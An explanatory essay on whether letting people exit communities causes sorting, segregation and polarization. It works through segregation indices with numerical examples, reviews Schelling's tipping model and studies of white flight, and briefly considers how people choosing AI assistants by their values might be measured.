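# Sorting, Segregation and Fragmentation as Costs of Letting People Leave

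## Exit as a way to live with disagreement, and the argument about its costs

Exit-based pluralism is a way of handling disagreement about values by letting people choose among communities or providers with different rules, so that nobody needs everyone else's agreement to live as they think right. Economists and political philosophers have proposed versions of it for towns, religious groups and whole societies. Critics reply that free movement causes harms, and that many of them fall on people who never moved.

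In a hypothetical town of 10,000 voters with one high school, 6,000 want strict discipline and a fixed list of subjects. The other 4,000 want a school built around projects that pupils choose, and would pay higher taxes to get it. The town can afford only one school. The majority can outvote the minority, which then pays for a school it dislikes. Either side can try to persuade the other, at meetings that may go on for years. Or the 4,000 can move to the next town, where the school already works the way they want. If they do, everyone gets the school they prefer without anyone changing their mind. But the old town then has 4,000 fewer voters to pay for heating the same building, and hardly anyone left to disagree with the majority at school board meetings.

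The economist Albert Hirschman gave these responses their usual names in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). "Exit" is leaving an unsatisfactory firm, organization or country, and "voice" is staying to try to change it. A shopper who switches brands uses exit, and a union member who campaigns against the union's leaders uses voice. Managers can learn what is wrong from a complaint, but a departure shows them only that something is wrong. Voice is also slower and more painful than exit, and it often fails. In Hirschman's account, Americans in particular have preferred to leave: settlers left Europe instead of fighting its feudal order, later generations could leave for the frontier, and successful families mark their rise by moving to better neighborhoods.

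When people leave, fewer remain to complain, and the loss is greater if, as Hirschman thought, those who care most about quality leave first. But leaving can also encourage protest. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving the country helped bring those who wanted to stay into the streets to demand change.

### Exit in place of unanimous agreement

A single rule for everyone needs either unanimous consent, which large groups almost never reach, or some way of overriding the people who object. Exit avoids this choice, at least in theory, because each rule binds only the people who have come to live under it or decided to stay.

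If a government asks people how much a park is worth to them, they have a reason to give a low figure and let others pay for it. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout argued that, for local services, moving house gets around this problem. Each town offers a fixed bundle of taxes and services, and a household shows what it wants by moving to a town or staying there, much as a shopper does by buying. The model has seven assumptions. Households move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and need not live near a job. No town's services help or harm its neighbors. Each bundle has a population size at which it costs least per resident (his example is a town whose beach suits 13,000 people), and towns try to reach that size and stay there.

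Nozick, an American philosopher, extended the idea from taxes to whole ways of life in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people were too different for any one community to suit them all, and Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his alternative as a "meta-utopia", a setting in which many utopias can exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, the framework protects each community's independence and each person's freedom to join or leave, and communities then compete for members. Since nobody knows in advance which communities suit which people, people find out by trying them. Socialists may found socialist communities on the same terms as anyone else. About 6 percent of Israeli adults had chosen to live in kibbutzim in the 1970s, and Nozick took this as a fair measure of how many people would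 choose socialist communities. The framework rules out only forcing everyone into one pattern.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wanted an even smaller role for central authority. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, he describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy under one authority. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the sea is the society and the islands are its associations. Each association makes its own rules and enforces them on its members, and those who will not comply leave or face exclusion. An association may be quite illiberal internally, but the society is liberal because people can form associations and move between them. Kukathas even rejected Nozick's minimal state as guardian of this arrangement, partly because its taxes might ruin communities that produce little surplus,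 according to the Natural Rights Libertarian blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*

### Sorting, segregation, fragmentation and polarization

Arguments about the costs of exit use four words that are easy to confuse. An imaginary city shows how they differ. It has a single government, and people of every income, race and party are spread evenly across its neighborhoods.

Sorting is the process by which people with similar incomes, identities or views end up in the same place, audience or service. Suppose that keen swimmers from every income group, race and party move to the streets near the beach. They have sorted themselves, yet each income group, race and party is still as evenly spread as before. (The city is now segregated by fondness for swimming, which no census records.)

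Segregation is a state in which groups are unevenly spread across places or audiences, whatever the cause. If the factory on the east side of a city closes and the people who live around it lose their wages, the city becomes segregated by income even though nobody has moved.

Municipal fragmentation is the division of one metropolitan area among many local governments. It can happen without sorting or segregation, as it would if a state legislature split a city into ten towns that each had the same mix of residents as the whole city.

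Polarization means either that views move further apart (ideological polarization) or that hostility between camps grows (affective polarization). For example, if a national referendum divides a city, neighbors who voted differently might harden their positions and stop speaking to each other, even though they all stay in the same houses under the same mayor.

In practice the four often occur together, and one can contribute to another. A town border gives people a reason to sort, because crossing it changes their taxes and schools. Once they have sorted, they have a reason to keep the border. Tiebout attributed the widespread dislike of plans to merge municipalities partly to residents' fear of losing the local pattern of taxes and services. But each of the four needs different evidence. A map that shows poor districts on one side of a city establishes segregation, but not whether anyone's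 choice produced it. Similarly, a survey that finds rising hostility between parties does not establish that moving house contributed to it.

### The argument in six premises

Tiebout, Nozick and Kukathas all justify the rules people live under largely by the fact that those people could go elsewhere. Critics argue that departures also affect other people and the way a society argues. One part of their argument concerns money and schools, and the other concerns opinion. Someone could reject either part and accept the other. For example, proof that nobody ends up poorer when neighbors leave would not answer the worry about living only among people who agree with each other.

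1. People who are free to leave sort themselves by income, race or values. Defenders of exit concede a good deal of this, since bringing together people of similar tastes is how their scheme works. Tiebout added in a footnote that a household also wants "to associate with 'nice' people", and that a larger number of towns helps it there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in Nozick an unnecessary presumption that chosen communities will be alike inside and differ only from one another. The premise goes further, because it holds that taste in towns follows income and race. It would be in trouble if most people turned out to move for jobs, rent or family and to land in places about as mixed as the ones they left. Evidence that laws, lenders or landlords did the separating would also tell against it, since the pattern would then not come from free choice.

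2. Sorting leaves groups in separate places with unequal resources. The mechanism is local taxation. Suppose the average home is worth $600,000 in one town and $200,000 in the next. A property tax of 1 percent raises $6,000 per home in the richer town and $2,000 in the poorer one, which would have to charge 3 percent to spend as much. Poorer families cannot simply follow the money, because a town can limit who comes in. Tiebout himself listed zoning laws and unspoken agreements among realtors as means by which a town of the right size keeps its population steady. Against this premise one would look for state or national grants large enough to even out local budgets, or for sorting by tastes that rich and poor share.

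3. Leaving makes those who stay worse off. Labaree (2021), in *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy*, states the case for schools. For well-off parents who dislike their school, a private school or another district is easier than a fight to improve the one they have, and their departure solves their own problem while it undercuts the education of the children who remain. To test this, researchers have to compare people who stayed with similar people in places that few residents left, and a finding of no difference would count against it. So would signs that the threat of departure improves services. Tiebout expected something like that, on the ground that a city manager whose taxes run above those of similar towns will soon be out of a job.

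4. People surrounded by the like-minded hear less disagreement and grow more extreme or more hostile. The premise makes two claims, one about what people hear and one about what it does to them, and either could be false. Someone who lives among allies may still meet opponents at work, in the family or in the news. Someone who seldom meets an opponent may hold the same opinions, just as mildly, for a lifetime. The premise would also suffer if contact with the other side proved to make people angrier. Tiebout's model leaves no room for any such change, because it takes preferences as settled before anybody moves, though he granted that real preferences are not. Hirschman offered a thought that runs close to this premise: Americans may be so conformist because people who can always leave an unpleasant place have little reason to contradict anyone in it.

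5. Leavers do not bear these losses, so the consent shown by moving or staying does not cover them. A choice justifies what happens to the chooser. If 4,000 voters leave and the old town's school declines, the families who remain did not agree to that. Tiebout reached his result by assuming that nothing spills over from one town to another. When he relaxed the assumption, he allowed that a town suffers if its neighbor polices badly, and that large enough effects of this kind may call for some form of integration. Hirschman described the effects of American departures on the places people left as an unintended side effect, about which the movers soon "couldn't care less". Staying is weak evidence of consent as well. In the model a household that stays must like the town, because moving is free, whereas a real one may lack the money to go. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*,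 press that point against Kukathas: a right to leave without coercion is too little unless people also have the capability to use it. Two kinds of reply could defeat the premise. One is factual, that the losses are small or that leavers go on paying their share through regional or state taxes. The other is moral, that nobody has a claim on their neighbors' continued company, so that the loss of it needs no one's consent.

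6. Choosing an AI system by its values resembles choosing a community, so it would bring costs like those in premise 4. Picture the two sides of the school dispute putting their questions to chat assistants, each side having picked one whose answers suit its outlook. Nobody's school loses a taxpayer when a neighbor switches assistants, so this premise leaves out the material losses and concerns only what people hear and come to think. In one respect the comparison is stronger than it first appears. Tiebout considered an extreme version of his model with an unlimited number of communities, and set it aside as unrealistic because it ends with each person as their own municipal government. Personalization, in which one AI system gives different users different answers because of what it knows or infers about them, comes close to that case. In other respects the comparison may break down. People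 may pick an assistant for its price or skill and pay little attention to its values. They may use several at once, which a family choosing a town cannot do. Assistants with different values may still report the same facts, and an hour spent with one of them may take nothing away from the time people spend arguing with each other.

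## How segregation and isolation are measured

Testing whether free movement separates people requires a measure of how separated they are. The Census Bureau's *Measures of Residential Segregation* describes 19 such measures. Some compare how evenly two groups are spread over a city, and others estimate how likely their members are to meet. The rest cover how much land a group occupies, how near the center it lives, and whether its neighborhoods adjoin. Arguments about exit mostly concern evenness and likely contact, and a city may look highly segregated on one of these but hardly segregated on the other.

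### Four indices for one city

Suppose a city has 800 households of group A and 200 of group B, living in four census tracts of 250 households each. Census tracts are small areas for which the Census Bureau publishes population counts.

| Tract | A households | B households | Share of the city's A | Share of the city's B | B's share of the tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 10 | 30% | 5% | 4% |
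| 2 | 230 | 20 | 28.75% | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 130 | 120 | 16.25% | 60% | 48% |

In the formulas below, aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of A and B households in tract i, and tᵢ is their sum. A, B and T are the city totals, P is B's share of the city's households (here 0.2), and Σ means the sum over all tracts.

The dissimilarity index, D, compares how the two groups spread over the tracts:

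D = ½ Σ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

Tract 1 has 30 percent of the A households and 5 percent of the B households, a gap of 25 points. The gaps in the other three tracts are 18.75, 0 and 43.75 points. The four gaps add up to 87.5 points, and D is half of that, 43.75 points or 0.4375. The formula halves the sum because a surplus in one tract is always a shortage in another. The Census Bureau explains D as the share of a group that would have to move for every neighborhood to have the same mix as the whole area. If the A households stay put, 87.5 of the 200 B households, or 43.75 percent, would have to leave tract 4, with 50 moving to tract 1 and 37.5 to tract 2. D is 0 when every tract has the same mix as the city and 1 when no tract contains both groups.

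Exposure and isolation describe the surroundings of a typical household:

B's exposure to A = Σ (bᵢ/B) × (aᵢ/tᵢ)

B's isolation = Σ (bᵢ/B) × (bᵢ/tᵢ)

B's isolation is the average, across all B households, of B's share of the household's tract. Five percent of B households live in a tract that is 4 percent B, 10 percent in one that is 8 percent B, and so on, which gives 0.348. B's exposure to A is the remainder, 0.652. The two groups' exposures to each other are unequal when the groups differ in size. The average B household lives in a tract that is 65 percent A, while the average A household lives in one that is 16 percent B.

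An isolation of 0.348 is hard to judge alone, because B's isolation would be 0.2 even if B households lived evenly across the city. The variance ratio, V, subtracts this baseline and rescales the result so that it runs from 0 to 1:

V = (B's isolation − P) / (1 − P)

Here that is 0.148 divided by 0.8, or 0.185. The name comes from another way to compute the index. If each B household has a score of 1 and each A household a score of 0, the variance of the scores is P(1 − P), or 0.16. Replacing each household's score with B's share of its tract lowers the variance to 0.0296, which is 18.5 percent of 0.16, so tracts account for 18.5 percent of the variation in who belongs to which group. The Census Bureau calls the index the correlation ratio, or eta squared, and the sociologist Mark Fossett prefers "separation index" in *New Methods for Measuring and Analyzing Segregation* (2017).

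The information theory index, H, uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a population is. With two groups, entropy is 0 when everyone belongs to the same group and 1 when the groups are equal in size:

E = P log₂(1/P) + (1 − P) log₂(1/(1 − P))

H = Σ tᵢ(E − Eᵢ) / (T × E)

E is the entropy of the city and Eᵢ is that of tract i. The city's entropy is 0.722, and the tracts' entropies are 0.242, 0.402, 0.722 and 0.999. The tract average is 0.591, which is 18.1 percent below the city's entropy, so H is 0.181. Tract 4 lowers H because it is almost evenly split and so more mixed than the city as a whole, even though B households cluster there.

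### The same index for news audiences

In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) examine whether conservatives and liberals get their news from different places. They adapt an index from research on racial segregation, with websites and newspapers in place of census tracts. For each outlet, they calculate the conservative share of visitors, excluding people with no stated leaning. A person's exposure to conservatives is the average of this share across the outlets they visit. The isolation index is the average conservative's exposure to conservatives minus the average liberal's. It equals 1 (reported as 100 points) if all conservatives read one site and all liberals another, and 0 if everybody reads the same site.

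In the four-tract city, this is A's exposure to A (0.837) minus B's exposure to A (0.652), which gives 0.185, the same as the variance ratio.

The two always agree. If you average A's share of the tract over all 1,000 households, you must get A's share of the city, which is 0.8. The A households supply 80 percent of that average and the B households 20 percent, so 0.8 × 0.837 + 0.2 × 0.652 = 0.8. Write X for A's exposure to A and Y for B's exposure to A, and the general rule is (1 − P)X + PY = 1 − P. Solve for X and subtract Y:

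X − Y = 1 − Y/(1 − P) = ((1 − Y) − P) / (1 − P)

Since 1 − Y is B's isolation, the right-hand side is the formula for V.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also explain the measure in terms of chance encounters. If each household in the city talked to one household drawn at random from its own tract, about 26.1 percent of these conversations would be between an A household and a B household. If the whole city were a single tract, the share would be 32 percent, so the division into tracts removes 18.5 percent of the conversations between the groups.

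Here "isolation index" always means the difference between the two exposures (0.185). The Census Bureau uses the same name for what the formulas above call B's isolation (0.348).

### How the same homes give different results

The table below recomputes the indices after changes to the city, and adds a small town for comparison.

| Case | D | B's isolation | Variance ratio (isolation index) | H |
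|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four-tract city | 0.438 | 0.348 | 0.185 | 0.181 |
| Four times as many B households in every tract | 0.438 | 0.630 | 0.260 | 0.202 |
| Tract 1 merged with 2, and 3 with 4 | 0.438 | 0.298 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| Tract 1 merged with 4, and 2 with 3 | 0.188 | 0.218 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| A town of 990 A and 10 B households | 0.505 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.125 |

In the second row, group B is four times as large in every tract, while group A is unchanged. D does not change, because B's households are distributed over the tracts exactly as before. B's isolation nearly doubles, because the average B household now has many more B neighbors. A historian could therefore correctly report steady segregation using D or a steep rise using isolation. H also rises, from 0.181 to 0.202, although the Census Bureau counts it among the measures of evenness, which it describes as independent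 of the groups' relative sizes. Births and immigration can therefore cause part of a trend in H or the variance ratio, even if nobody chooses a neighborhood differently.

In the last row, D is high even though B households have plenty of contact with A households. The town has ten tracts of 100 households, and five of those tracts have two B households each. D is above 0.5 because about half of the B households would have to move for an even spread. Yet every B household lives in a tract that is 98 percent A. Fossett sees no established reason to treat uneven spread as important when the groups still live together. D can also be low when a group has little contact with the other. If every tract in a city is 98 percent A, D is 0, but the average A household has hardly any B neighbors. The claim that like-minded people hear less disagreement is about contact, so a low D is not evidence against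 it.

Results also depend on where the tract lines are drawn. Suppose the four tracts form a square, with 1 and 2 in the top row, 4 below 1, and 3 below 2. If the Census Bureau published figures only for the top and bottom halves, D would still be 0.4375. If it published figures only for the left and right halves, D would be 0.1875 and the variance ratio would fall almost to zero, though no household had moved. Smaller areas can reveal more segregation. Tract 3 adds nothing to D because its mix matches the city's. But if all 50 of its B households live in one half of the tract, splitting the tract into those halves raises D from 0.4375 to about 0.59.

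The usual formulas are biased for very small areas because they count each household as its own neighbor. If a large city that is 20 percent B assigned homes at random on blocks of ten households, the average B household would be on a block that was 28 percent B, because it is one of the ten, and the average A household would be on a block that was 18 percent B. The isolation index would be about 0.10 even though nobody had sorted. Fossett, and Gentzkow and Shapiro, remove this bias by leaving each person out of the count of their own surroundings. In the four-tract city, this lowers B's isolation only from 0.348 to 0.345.

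### Counting each voter's nearest neighbors

Brown and Enos (2021), in *The measurement of partisan sorting for 180 million voters*, measured sorting without relying on census tract boundaries. They used the home address of every registered voter in the United States to identify the 1,000 registered voters living nearest to each, then calculated the proportion belonging to each party. They found that many voters have almost no neighbors from the other party.

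Nearer neighbors count for more in their measure:

Isolation of a voter = Σ wₖpₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = 1/(distance to neighbor k)

Here pₖ is the probability that neighbor k belongs to the voter's own party, and the sum runs over the 1,000 neighbors. For example, a Democrat might have just three neighbors: a Democrat 10 meters away and Republicans 20 and 100 meters away. One neighbor in three shares her party, but the inverse-distance weights are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, so her isolation is 0.1/0.16, or about 0.63. Squaring the distances raises it to about 0.79.

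Brown and Enos report in the article's *Supplemental Information* that they traced the 50,000 nearest neighbors of 10,000 randomly chosen voters and stopped at 1,000 because additional neighbors barely changed the results. The choice of weighting mattered more. Squaring the distances gave more extreme isolation across the country, while weighting neighbors by rank (nearest, second nearest and so on) gave less extreme isolation. The method avoids arbitrary tract boundaries but requires an assumption about how fast contact declines with distance.

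That assumption also affects the comparison with older measures. Brown and Enos found that measures based on cities, ZIP codes and tracts made voters look less isolated on average, but made a large share of individual voters look more isolated than they are. They treat these gaps as errors in the older measures. That is fair if people mix mainly with those who live closest, but less so if they mix with the whole neighborhood at its school or supermarket.

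The party labels are also partly guesses. Only 30 states and the District of Columbia record party registration. For other voters, Brown and Enos used the last party primary in which the person voted. Where that failed, they estimated a probability from race, age, gender, turnout and the precinct's 2016 vote. They tested these estimates in a survey and got a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) of 0.23. They read this as about 77 percent accuracy, which is generous, because giving every voter a 50 percent chance of being a Democrat would score 0.25. The estimates did correlate with the party people reported, and averaging over 1,000 neighbors cancels many individual errors, but a single voter's estimated label is weak evidence.

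A home address also doesn't show whom a person meets during the rest of the day, and Jacob Brown and Enos acknowledge that people may meet supporters of the other party elsewhere. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (Megan Brown, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) checks how much this matters. The study measures the partisan share of a person's 1,000 nearest neighbors, without weighting by distance. It also asked 2,270 people how many of their neighbors, friends and coworkers were Democrats or Republicans. People who reported like-minded neighbors also tended to report like-minded friends and coworkers. That supports using neighbors as a stand-in for a person's wider contacts, though all three answers came from the same person, and someone who overestimates agreement among neighbors may do the same for coworkers.

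Phone location data avoid this weakness for race. *Experienced Segregation* (Athey, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020) used them to follow people through the places they visited during the day. People were much less isolated by race than their home neighborhoods implied, although cities with more isolated neighborhoods also tended to have more isolation during the day. For friendships, Diemer, Regan and Tang (2026) built an index that combines residential isolation with Facebook data on how densely neighborhoods are connected. Neither measure records conversation, so neither can show whether neighbors from opposite parties ever discuss an election.

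### When the unit is an audience

A household lives in one tract, but a reader may use several news sites. Suppose the four tracts are four websites, and each of the 1,000 people reads only one. The isolation index is still 0.185. Now suppose that everyone also visits a fifth site once a day, and its audience is 80 percent A, like the population. Half of each person's visits now go to a site that everyone shares, so the index falls by half, to 0.0925. An index based only on each person's favorite site would stay at 0.185, because nobody's favorite has changed.

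Visits are a crude unit because they ignore how long people stay. If people spend nine minutes on their own site for every minute on the shared one, an index based on minutes is 0.167, close to where it started. Gentzkow and Shapiro counted one visit for each day a person opened a site, because that came closest to what they could measure for television and newspapers. On the same kind of browsing data, their index was 5.3 points with daily visits, 3.2 with monthly visits and 10.8 with minutes. An index that averages over visits also gives someone who opens twenty sites a day twenty times the weight of someone who opens one. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that counting each person equally would lower their index by about 30 percent.

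A website's audience is also only a rough guide to what any one visitor reads. Conservatives may go to a newspaper's opinion pages while liberals read its foreign news. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that audience is still a clue to content, since American newspapers with more conservative readers also tend to have a more conservative slant. On social media, it is unclear what even counts as an outlet. Megan Brown and colleagues estimated what share of the accounts each Twitter user follows lean toward the user's own party. This is the online counterpart of their neighbor measure, but users may not see the posts of every account they follow. Brown and colleagues also had to assume that a 33 percent share of like-minded accounts means the same amount of contact as a 33 percent share of like-minded neighbors.

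### What an index of AI use would need

An index for AI assistants could start from Gentzkow and Shapiro's design. They used data from comScore, whose panel members install software that records their browsing, and about 12,000 of those members answered a survey that asked for their political outlook. For AI use, researchers would also need to ask people about their politics rather than rely on an assistant's guess about its user, because that guess may be what shapes the answers. They would also need to know every assistant each person uses, for how long, and which conversations concern politics or public affairs, since an hour of help with a spreadsheet doesn't expose anyone to political opinions.

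With those data, each assistant could take the place of a tract. The index would show whether conservatives and liberals choose different products, but it would miss personalization. If the whole country used one assistant, the index would be 0, even if that assistant gave conservatives and liberals opposite accounts of the same event. Treating each user's version as a separate outlet would not help, because each outlet would have an audience of one. The formula leaves each person out of their own surroundings, so there would be nobody left to count.

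Researchers would therefore have to measure the answers themselves. They could score each answer for political slant or for the facts it reports, then subtract the average for liberals from the average for conservatives. But conservatives and liberals also ask different questions, which might explain a gap between the averages. To control for this, researchers could ask identical questions from accounts with different histories, or compare only users who asked nearly the same thing.

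The companies that run the assistants hold the conversations and whatever their systems have stored about each user. But each company sees only its own product and has no particular reason to know how its users vote. Researchers can use a browsing panel to cover several assistants and can ask its members about politics, but the panel records only which sites members opened, not the answers they got. Users could donate copies of their own conversations, but those willing to do so may differ from those who are not. Megan Brown and colleagues could match voters to Twitter accounts by name and city because the accounts were public, but private chats can't be matched this way. An index that covered both the choice of assistant and personalization would require either several companies willing to let outsiders survey their users and score the answers, or a panel whose members hand over their chats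 from every assistant they use.

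## How individual moves segregate neighborhoods, and what drove white flight

Critics of exit claim that people who are free to move sort themselves by income, race or values. Researchers have tested the claim for race mainly in American cities, where most black and white families lived in separate neighborhoods for much of the twentieth century. One explanation for this separation is "white flight". In *Competition in the Promised Land*, Boustan (2014) uses the term only for white families who left a city because its racial makeup was changing, since many others moved to the suburbs for different reasons. Another explanation is that laws, lenders and mobs kept black families out of the places white families moved to, which would count against the critics' claim.

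### Two groups and one neighborhood

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) imagined a neighborhood that everybody prefers to the alternatives unless it has too many households from the other group. Each household has a limit, the highest ratio of other-group to own-group households it accepts. It moves out when the ratio passes its limit and comes back when the ratio falls within it again. The least tolerant leave first, the most tolerant enter first, and nobody tries to predict what the others will do.

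His first example has 100 white households and 50 black ones. In each group the most tolerant household accepts two of the other group for each one of its own, the median household accepts equal numbers, and the least tolerant accepts none. The limits fall in a straight line. If you rank households from most to least tolerant, white household number w accepts up to 2(1 − w/100) black households per white household, and black household number b accepts up to 2(1 − b/50) white households per black household. Multiplying each limit by the size of the group gives the largest number of the other group that leaves everyone content:

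Black households that w white households accept = 2w(1 − w/100)

White households that b black households accept = 2b(1 − b/50)

Fifty white households accept 50 black ones, but 90 white households accept only 18, because the last to arrive are the least tolerant.

Suppose the neighborhood starts with the 25 most tolerant households of each group. By the formulas, the 25 white households would accept up to 37 black ones, and the 25 black households would accept up to 25 white ones, so all 50 are content. But the next most tolerant white household, which lives outside, accepts 1.48 black households per white one, well above the actual ratio of one, so it moves in. White households now outnumber black ones 26 to 25, and the least tolerant black household, which accepts no more than equal numbers, leaves. Its departure makes the ratio worse for the black households that stay. The table shows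 what happens to them if no more white households arrive.

| Black households present | White households per black household | Black households that accept this ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.04 | 24 |
| 24 | 1.08 | 22 |
| 22 | 1.18 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.30 | 17 |
| 17 | 1.53 | 11 |
| 11 | 2.36 | 0 |

In fact, more white households would arrive at every step, since as many as 85 of them would be content with 25 black neighbors. The black households would therefore leave sooner. Once the last black household has left, even the white household that accepts no black neighbors moves in. The neighborhood ends with 100 white households and no black ones, although all 50 original households were happy with the initial mix.

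There is one mix from which nobody wants to move, at about 22 white and 34 black households, but it cannot last. With 34 black neighbors, any number of white households from about 22 to about 78 would be content, so 22 is the minimum. If one white family leaves for a job in another city, the remaining 21 face 1.62 black households for each white one. Only 19 of them accept that ratio. As the others leave, the ratio rises until only 10 accept it, and then none does. If an extra white family arrives instead, there is room for dozens more, and as they move in, the black households leave. The only stable outcomes are an all-white neighborhood and an all-black one, depending on the starting numbers and how fast each group moves.

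More tolerance can produce a stable mix. If each group has 100 households and the most tolerant accept being outnumbered five to one, 80 of each can live together indefinitely, while the 20 least tolerant of each group live elsewhere. With the same limits but only 50 black households, white households overwhelm the neighborhood again. Schelling found that less tolerance can make this neighborhood more integrated. If the 60 least tolerant white households refuse to have any black neighbors, they stay away, and a mix of about 40 and 40 becomes stable.

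The limits in these examples could describe households that like mixed neighborhoods but do not want to be heavily outnumbered. Schelling also tried a checkerboard version in which each counter needed at least three neighbors of its own color in the eight squares around it, with no limit on neighbors of the other color. He moved the counters that fell short until every counter met the requirement. On average, just over 75 percent of a counter's neighbors were then of its own color, and 38 percent of counters had no neighbor of the other color.

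In Schelling's model, mild preferences are enough to separate people almost completely, so we cannot infer from a map of a segregated city how strongly its residents dislike each other. The model does not show that mild preferences separated any actual city. Schelling deliberately left out organized exclusion and sorting by income, and he allowed that his own mechanism might rank only third as a public concern. According to the online notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012), the model is extremely beautiful and has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America came about. The second claim goes further than the model's limits justify, since whether American families moved this way is an empirical question.

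The model also bears on Tiebout's idea that households reveal their preferences by moving. Schelling noted that on maps from around 1970, it was easy to find neighborhoods that were nearly all white or nearly all black, but hard to find any where neither group made up more than three-quarters of residents. Mixed neighborhoods rarely stayed mixed long enough for a family to pay off its house. A family that wanted to live in one had almost none to choose from, so its move to a white or black neighborhood would not reflect its preference. Schelling wrote that "freedom of choice" is sometimes only the lack of enforceable contracts.

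### Tipping points in American neighborhoods

Real neighborhoods have a fixed number of homes, each with a price. Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), assumed that white buyers offer less once the minority share of a neighborhood passes some level. While the share is low, rising demand from minority buyers increases it gradually, and the neighborhood settles at each new mix. At the tipping point, one more minority family lowers what white families will pay by more than it lowers what minority families will pay. No mix is stable beyond it, so the neighborhood keeps moving toward an all-minority population even if minority demand later falls back.

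Card and colleagues looked for tipping points in census tracts from 104 to 114 large metropolitan areas, about 40,000 tracts in the later decades. They compared each tract's minority share at the start of a decade, counting everyone except non-Hispanic whites as minority, with the change in its white population over the next ten years. Nobody knows a city's tipping point beforehand, and anyone who searches noisy data for the biggest drop will find one by chance. They therefore searched in a random two-thirds of each city's tracts and measured the drop in the remaining third.

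| Decade | Average tipping point (minority share) | Drop in white growth just past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 11.9% | 12.1 points |
| 1980s | 13.5% | 13.6 points |
| 1990s | 14.5% | 7.3 points |

The drops are percentages of a tract's initial population. On average, a tract of 4,000 people just past the tipping point in the 1970s had about 480 fewer white residents ten years later than a similar tract just below it. The drops remained after Card and colleagues allowed for differences in income, unemployment and housing. They appeared in suburbs as well as central cities, and in the 1970s and 1980s they were largest in tracts with no neighboring tract past its own tipping point. The pattern is therefore unlikely to reflect only the outward growth of existing black neighborhoods. It did not appear in every city. In Pittsburgh in the 1980s, for example, white population growth changed smoothly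 with the minority share.

White attitudes seem to affect where the tipping point lies. Card and colleagues built an index of these attitudes for each city from white respondents' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, on laws against interracial marriage, school busing, and whether white people have a right to keep black people out of their neighborhoods. They estimate that, with other differences between the cities held constant, the tipping point would be about 7.5 percentage points higher in San Diego, where white residents were relatively tolerant, than in Memphis, where they were less so.

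These results are strong evidence that white numbers change at a threshold, but weaker evidence of flight. Censuses count residents every ten years, so a shortfall of white residents could mean that families left or that fewer came. In tracts with land to build on, much of the shortfall came from fewer white families arriving. New construction there fell sharply past the tipping point, and minority numbers hardly rose faster. Minority newcomers replaced white residents one for one only in built-up tracts, where the white loss and the minority gain were 4.7 points each. Rents and house prices showed little or no sudden fall at the threshold, which does not suggest general panic selling. Card and colleagues describe tipped neighborhoods as changing rapidly, but this overstates the change in the 1990s, when passing the tipping point raised a tract's minority share by only 3.4 points over the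 decade compared with tracts just below it.

Other evidence contradicts the first example above, in which any mixed neighborhood becomes all white or all minority. Card and his coauthors tested whether neighborhoods with a minority share below the tipping point return to being all white, and found that they attracted both white and minority residents. Mixed neighborhoods can therefore last as long as the minority share stays below the tipping point.

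### White departures from whole cities

A family that leaves a neighborhood may stay in the city, or it may also leave the city's taxes and schools. Between 1940 and 1970, four million black people left the South, mostly for large cities, while white families were moving to the suburbs. In the 1950s, each black arrival in a northern or western city was associated with about two white departures. White residents may have left because black migrants came, or they may have left for other reasons, such as a new highway, and black migrants then moved into the cheaper housing they left.

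Boustan, in *Was Postwar Suburbanization "White Flight"?* (2010), separated these possibilities with an instrument, a source of change in black arrivals that has nothing to do with conditions in the receiving city. First she predicted how many black residents would leave each southern county from local conditions, such as the share of its land planted in cotton. Machines were replacing cotton workers in the 1940s and again in the 1960s, and a county with 10 percentage points more of its land in cotton lost about six more black residents per hundred in the 1940s. Then she assigned the predicted migrants to the northern cities where earlier migrants from the same state had settled in the late 1930s. These migration routes were very persistent. Mississippi's black population lived mostly along one interstate railroad, and its migrants went to the railroad's main hubs, Chicago and St. Louis.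 More of Alabama's migrants went to Detroit. Job losses on Alabama's cotton farms therefore predict black arrivals in Detroit, regardless of what white families there were planning.

With this instrument, Boustan estimated about 2.7 white departures for each black arrival, with a range of 2.3 to 3.0 across versions of the calculation. The estimate is at least as large as the simple correlation, so black migrants were not just choosing cities that white residents were already leaving.

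Some white residents would have left even if none of them cared about race. Suppose 1,000 black newcomers move to a city where builders add few homes. Prices rise, and some white residents leave because the suburbs are now a better bargain. Once 1,000 people have left, prices are back where they started and the departures stop. Housing prices can therefore explain at most one departure per arrival, and anything above that points to a dislike of the racial change itself. In the median city, which had 200,000 white residents, 19,000 black migrants arrived over the three decades and about 52,000 white residents left in response. As a result, the city's total population fell by 17 percent, about as much as another researcher had estimated it would fall when a new highway was built through a central city.

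Boustan could not tell whether those white families disliked having black neighbors or poor ones, since most of the migrants were poor. Nor could she separate reactions to neighborhood changes from reactions to citywide ones, such as changes in tax rates or spending priorities. She did work out how many departures neighborhood tipping could account for. In a median city that received 6,000 black migrants in the 1940s, her estimate implies 16,200 white departures, of which housing prices may explain 6,000. About 5.8 percent of tracts had a black share of 5 to 12 percent, the range where she thought tipping might begin. If all of these tracts lost 16 percent of their white residents, 1,856 people would have left, less than a fifth of the other 10,200.

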